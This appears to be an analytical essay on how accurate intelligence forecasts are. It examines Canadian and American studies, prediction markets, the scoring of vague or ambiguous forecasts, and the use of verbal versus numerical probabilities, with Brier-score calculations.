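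In forecasting tournaments, many people forecast the same events, so researchers can compare their accuracy on the same questions. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* draws on more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 events. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu estimated forecasters' skill from two seasons of tournament data, using methods adapted from educational and psychological testing. They also accounted for how close each forecast was to the date the answer became known, since questions usually get easier as that date approaches.

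The questions also have to be able to show differences in skill, which they can't do if everyone gets them right or nobody can answer them. *Long range subjective probability* (2016), a study of forecasts about national borders and countries' nuclear status, argues for questions between those extremes.

### The American comparison

Stastny and Lehner came closer to such a test with American intelligence. They drew 99 questions from 41 reports published between October 2012 and May 2014, and administrators posted the questions on a classified prediction market, where participants traded points instead of money. The reports expressed their forecasts in words, so Stastny and Lehner recruited five experienced analysts to translate them into numbers, with one to four analysts per question. Each analyst first gave a personal probability, then read the report and estimated the probability it implied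 (the "imputed probability"), and then gave an updated personal probability.

The market's probabilities differed from the outcome (0 or 1) by 0.302 on average, and the imputed probabilities by 0.416. The calibration index was 0.047 for the market and 0.097 for the imputed probabilities, compared with 0.016 for the MEA division in 2014. Of the 24 events with an imputed probability around 70%, only 8 happened.

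The market had more recent information because its questions were posted 13 to 237 days after the reports came out. But its lead in accuracy was largest when the delay was shortest, and almost disappeared when the delay exceeded 50 days. Stastny and Lehner took this as a sign that newer information was not the main reason for the lead.

Difficult questions may explain why the market and the reports both did so much worse than the Canadians, but not why the market beat the reports, because both faced the same questions. Stastny and Lehner thought their questions "particularly challenging" and suspected that this caused the poor calibration. Only 24 of the 99 imputed probabilities fell in the top or bottom fifth of the scale, whereas more than half of the Canadian forecasts in 2014 were both correct and either at most 0.1 or at least 0.9.

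The market and the reports also overestimated how often events would happen. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman similarly found that officials were especially prone to false positives. The MEA division did not share this tendency. In 2014, its average forecast was within one percentage point of the share of events that happened.

Mandel replied in the 2019 commentary that Stastny and Lehner had not really measured the reports. The Brier scores Mandel calculated from their data were:

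| Source of the forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own view before reading | 0.194 |
| Imputed from the report | 0.252 |
| Readers' own view after reading | 0.150 |

The readers, working alone, did about as well as the market even before they read the reports (P = 0.74 for the difference), so it is doubtful that the market led because it pooled many opinions. Mandel also found a correlation of 0.52 between the readers' initial views and the probabilities they imputed, and argued that people can't simply set aside a forecast they have just made. The readers varied widely in accuracy, with Brier scores from 0.145 to 0.362, so different readers might have made the same reports look much better or worse.

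Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel’s (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, answered that two forecasts of the same events will correlate even if neither influenced the other. For example, someone who guesses Toronto's monthly temperatures and then copies the forecasts from a weather site will have two similar lists, even if the guesses did not affect the copying. To allow for this, they compared each reader's personal forecasts with the probabilities that other readers imputed. The average correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.43 when both came from the same reader. The difference between the squares of these figures suggests that a reader's own opinion explained only about 12% of the variance in the imputed probabilities.

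This answers the charge of heavy bias fairly well, but not the finding that the readers matched the market on their own. Lehner and Stastny also argued that they had scored the reports as readers understood them, and that there need not be any "correct" probability behind the words. That is reasonable, since policymakers have to interpret the words too. But the readers' imputed probabilities differed by 0.5 or more on 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers. If one reader takes a report to imply 20% and another 70%, the average is 45%, which neither reader took the report to imply.

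Mandel proposed a cleaner trial, in which analysts working in the usual way and participants in the market would answer the same questions. Adding outsiders without access to secret material would also test whether the forecasts were accurate because the questions were easy. It is too late to do this with the 2,013 Canadian forecasts, because anyone answering those questions now could already know the outcomes. An intelligence office could do it with new forecasts by giving the questions to a second group before the answers are known.

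## What the vague and unscored forecasts do to the result

Mandel and Barnes could not score 1,609 of the 3,622 forecasts in the 2018 study (44%), so the results described so far leave them out. In 993 cases the outcome was unclear. For example, an analyst might write that relations between two neighbours will worsen, and six months later the two have closed a border crossing but also signed a trade deal. The other 616 had clear outcomes, but their wording was too vague to convert into a probability.

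If analysts become vague when they know least, leaving out the vague forecasts makes their work look better than it was. There is some reason to suspect that they do. Manger and van der Weide (2025), in *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, examined 105 assessments that analysts in the Netherlands Armed Forces wrote during qualification training. The 50–50 assessments were significantly less rigorous, by American standards for intelligence work, than the successful predictions. This is weak evidence, because a trainee who writes "50–50" may have little in common with an experienced analyst who writes "could". An unclear outcome also needn't reflect the analyst's ignorance, since events are sometimes mixed.

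The problem was smaller in the 2014 study, where 67% of the MEA division's unconditional forecasts had both a number and a clear outcome. In the 2018 study, only 56% of forecasts were codable. The 2018 set probably contains the 2014 one. If so, it added about 1,300 forecasts, of which only about 500 were scored. Different coding rules may explain part of the drop. But some of the added reports were by analysts who did not use Barnes's lexicon, so the drop also fits the idea that the lexicon mainly helped by making forecasts clear enough to score.

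### Giving every unscored forecast a probability of 0.5

To address the worry, Mandel and Barnes put the 1,609 unscored forecasts back in and gave each a probability of 0.5, which they call a "cautious ignorance" rule. They then compared the whole set with a variety of guesswork strategies. The analysts still did much better, with what Mandel and Barnes describe as a large effect size. The rule can be applied without knowing the 993 unclear outcomes, because a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

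The following figures are arithmetic on the published scores, not results from the paper. The 2,013 scored forecasts had a mean Brier score of about 0.059. Adding 1,609 forecasts, each scored at 0.25, raises the mean to 0.144. Someone who always answered 0.5 would score 0.25, someone who picked probabilities at random between 0 and 1 would average 0.333, and someone who tossed a coin and reported the result as certain would average 0.5.

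The combined forecasts were almost bound to beat always answering 0.5, because averaging forecasts that score better than 0.25 with others that score exactly 0.25 must give a result better than 0.25. The calculation still shows how much the others worsen the score, which more than doubles. Guesswork is also a low standard, and a well-read outsider might beat it comfortably.

Nor is 0.5 the worst possible assumption. Readers might have taken a vague forecast as pointing one way, with a probability of, say, 75%. The result then depends on how often it pointed the right way:

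| How readers took the 1,609 unscored forecasts | Mean score for those forecasts | Mean score for all 3,622 |
|---|---|---|
| 75%, right three times in four | 0.188 | 0.116 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.144 |
| 75%, right half the time | 0.313 | 0.172 |
| 75%, always wrong | 0.563 | 0.283 |

The whole set would do worse than always answering 0.5 only in the last row. That row is a limit rather than a realistic estimate, because analysts would have to know a great deal about the future to be wrong every time. At 75%, the unscored forecasts would need to point the wrong way about 85% of the time to bring the overall score up to 0.25. If the analysts had no idea, the score would be about 0.172.

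The overall Brier score would be worse if readers took the unscored forecasts as more certain. If they took every one as 95% certain, it would reach 0.25 if 54% of those forecasts were wrong. Readers are unlikely to take "might" as 95% certain, but some of the 993 forecasts with unclear outcomes may have used firm language about a badly defined event.

So the accuracy result holds under most reasonable assumptions about the missing forecasts, but it is much weaker evidence that the reports were useful. Under Mandel and Barnes's rule, 44% of the forecasts did not indicate which outcome was more likely. Such a forecast can still be worth printing if it alerts a minister to a danger they had not considered, but it does not help the minister decide how much to spend on preparing for it.

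### The checks in the 2014 study

Mandel and Barnes tried two corrections of this kind in 2014. About 20% of the forecasts with numbers had ambiguous outcomes. The coders had recorded, where they could, which way the evidence leaned. Mandel and Barnes therefore counted a partial occurrence as 0.75, a partial non-occurrence as 0.25 and an unknown outcome as 0.5. Including these forecasts raised the mean Brier score from 0.074 to 0.090.

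Scoring an unclear outcome as 0.5 is lenient because it limits how wrong a forecast can be. A forecast of 0.9 then scores 0.16. But if the event either happened or didn't, and the coders couldn't tell which, the true score is either 0.01 or 0.81, which average 0.41. Treating all the coders' values as probabilities in this way gives a 2014 score of roughly 0.13 to 0.14, compared with Mandel and Barnes's 0.090. Their figure is fair only if the events coded as 0.5 did partly happen.

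The other correction dealt with the roughly 16% of unconditional forecasts, 372 in all, that had no number because the analyst had used a word such as "could" or "might". Mandel and Barnes assumed that readers would take these words to mean even odds, and got a mean score of 0.097. An even-odds forecast scores 0.25, and adding all 372 at that score would have given a mean of about 0.109, so the calculation must have left some out or given them partial outcomes.

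Mandel and Barnes concluded that the choice of cases had not biased their results. That seems broadly right for the Brier score, but the exclusions undermine their argument that the shortage of forecasts between 0.4 and 0.6 was a sign that analysts were not just playing it safe. If "could" and "might" mean about 0.5, the analysts did play it safe in about one unconditional forecast in six, and those forecasts were missing from the middle of the scale only because they had no number.

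### What individual readers understood

Different readers can interpret even a codable forecast as different probabilities. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) describe an example from 1961 in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion about a 30% chance of success, but wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The officer who wrote the report expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

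The median readings behind the 2018 scores hide such differences. The size of the effect is easy to work out for the average reading, which will be close to the median when readings spread evenly. For $M$ readers who take a phrase to mean $r_1, r_2, \ldots, r_M$, with average $\bar{r}$:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}(r_j - o)^2 = (\bar{r} - o)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(r)$$

The term on the left is the average of the readers' individual Brier scores, and the first term on the right is the Brier score of their average reading. The difference is the variance of the readings, which is never negative. Suppose three readers take "likely" to mean 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9, and the event happens. Their scores are 0.16, 0.0625 and 0.01, which average 0.0775. Their average reading is 0.75, which scores 0.0625.

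If readings typically differed from their average by 0.15, the variance would be 0.0225, and a score of 0.059 would become about 0.08. The true increase could be smaller, because many of the scored forecasts were near-certain and readers probably disagree less about the phrases used for near-certainty. An increase of 0.0225 could still explain the drop in accuracy that Mandel and Irwin found.

### Asking readers what a vague forecast means

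Researchers can have readers put numbers on vague forecasts instead of discarding them, as Stastny and Lehner did with the American reports. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues had already tried this in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (2012), with 14 documents: nine from the private intelligence company Stratfor, three from the defence publisher Jane's, and the declassified key judgments of two US National Intelligence Estimates. They extracted 237 events. Three to six readers put numbers on the forecasts in each document, and other people, who did not see the documents, judged whether the events had happened.

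The readers coped surprisingly well. For all but one of the 237 events, most readers were willing to give a probability. On the 201 events where all three main readers did so, their answers agreed fairly closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.70 (1 would mean identical answers). But some readers tended to give higher probabilities than others. One averaged 0.71 and another 0.62.

In a chapter of the NATO report, Mandel describes Lehner and colleagues' study as one of 187 forecasts and criticises it for dropping qualifiers from the original statements. For example, one intelligence estimate described Turkey as "determined to eliminate" a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq. Lehner and colleagues changed this to say that Turkey *will* eliminate it, and the three readers gave probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The criticism is less damaging because the readers also had the original document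 and could restore the missing qualifier themselves. But describing Turkey as determined to eliminate the safe haven doesn't amount to forecasting that it will succeed, so the estimate may not have contained any probability for the readers to find.

Hindsight is a more serious problem. Readers inferred the probabilities for 11 of the 14 documents in 2010, but those documents dated from 2006 and 2007. A reader who remembers whether an event happened may find it hard to judge how likely the text made it seem. This adds to the objection in Mandel's 2019 commentary that readers' own views affect the probabilities they infer. The other three documents, from 2011, avoid the hindsight problem because readers inferred the probabilities before the events were due.

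Lehner and colleagues also treated ambiguous outcomes generously, counting an event as having happened if one judge said it had and another didn't know. They measured accuracy by the absolute gap between probability and outcome, which is easy to understand but rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect an average error of 0.42 by saying 70% and only 0.30 by saying 100%.

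The method would suit the 616 Canadian forecasts whose only defect was their wording, provided the readers were new and did not know the outcomes. It would help less with the other 993, because careful reading cannot establish what happened in those cases.

### Words and numbers

Standard word lists are still normal practice. British analysts use a fixed set of terms called the Probability Yardstick, according to the government's guidance *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). Such a list loses some information even if every reader understands it perfectly, because it forces different probabilities into the same category. Friedman and colleagues measured that loss with 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people in the Good Judgment Project, the group with which Tetlock and Mellers won their forecasting tournament. They rounded each numerical forecast to the midpoint of its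 category and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became, on average across questions:

| Categories | All forecasters | Superforecasters (top 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven official US terms | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven of equal width | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three, like low, moderate and high confidence | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two, like "we judge" or its opposite | 31.4% | 562.0% |

The percentages for superforecasters are huge partly because their errors were so small. A correct forecast of 0.99 scores 0.0001. Rounding it to 0.93 raises the score to about 0.005, which is about fifty times as large but still tiny. The official US terms do better than seven equal categories because they have narrow bands for probabilities near 0 and 1, where good forecasters make many of their predictions.

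Rounding ordinary forecasters' numbers to seven well-chosen terms loses very little accuracy. It raises their mean score of 0.153 by 0.7%, or about 0.001, whereas differences between readers could plausibly add 0.0225. Friedman and colleagues assume in their rounding that everyone reads a term as the midpoint of its range, so they leave out misunderstanding. The better argument for numbers in a report like the MEA division's is therefore that readers would understand them in the same way, and finer distinctions matter less. The division's nine-point scale was probably fine enough for most of its analysts, since even superforecasters could reliably distinguish only about 11 levels on average.

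Many analysts still dislike numbers. Friedman and colleagues quote the intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal, who warns that numbers suggest "a degree of precision that does not exist" and asks how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance. Perhaps no one could check the difference in a single forecast, but it is measurable over many. If events happen 70% of the time, calling them 60% likely instead of 70% adds 0.01 to the average Brier score. Replacing the number with "likely" doesn't make the analyst's knowledge any more precise, and it leaves the reader to guess the number.

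Levin (2025), in *Re-envisioning and Calibrating Certainty, Probability, and Confidence in Qualitative Analytic Judgments*, objects to applying quantified probability uncritically where data are scarce and comparable cases are few. Levin would separate the probability that analysts communicate from their certainty in the underlying argument, and test that certainty by mapping the argument. This could expose weak reasoning, but a reader deciding whether to prepare for a coup still needs to know roughly how likely one is. The MEA analysts evidently avoided the overconfidence that numbers produced in the survey experiments.

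Some of the resistance is to scoring itself. In *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010) reported that many in the US intelligence community preferred to evaluate analysis through critical review. Lehner et al. pointed out that experts in other complex fields often draw the wrong lessons when they assess themselves only through critical review.

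Numerical probabilities would not have made most of the unscored Canadian forecasts scorable, however, because more of them had an unclear event than an unclear probability. One Stratfor document predicted that the Iranian nuclear crisis would likely end with Tehran "backing down". Changing "likely" to 75% wouldn't help anyone decide whether a negotiated settlement counts as backing down. Forecast writers told Lehner and colleagues that strict clarity would stop them from saying what they mean, and they have a point, because "backing down" conveys a loss of face that a list of treaty terms would miss. An analyst could keep the phrase and add a checkable event, such as Iran halting enrichment by a given date.

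RAND, an American research organisation, currently gives similar advice. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) recommend adding probabilistic reasoning and structured question design to the methods analysts already use, such as scenario planning and red-team analysis. Writing the question carefully at the start would address the 993 forecasts with unclear outcomes, and attaching a probability to the answer would address the other 616.
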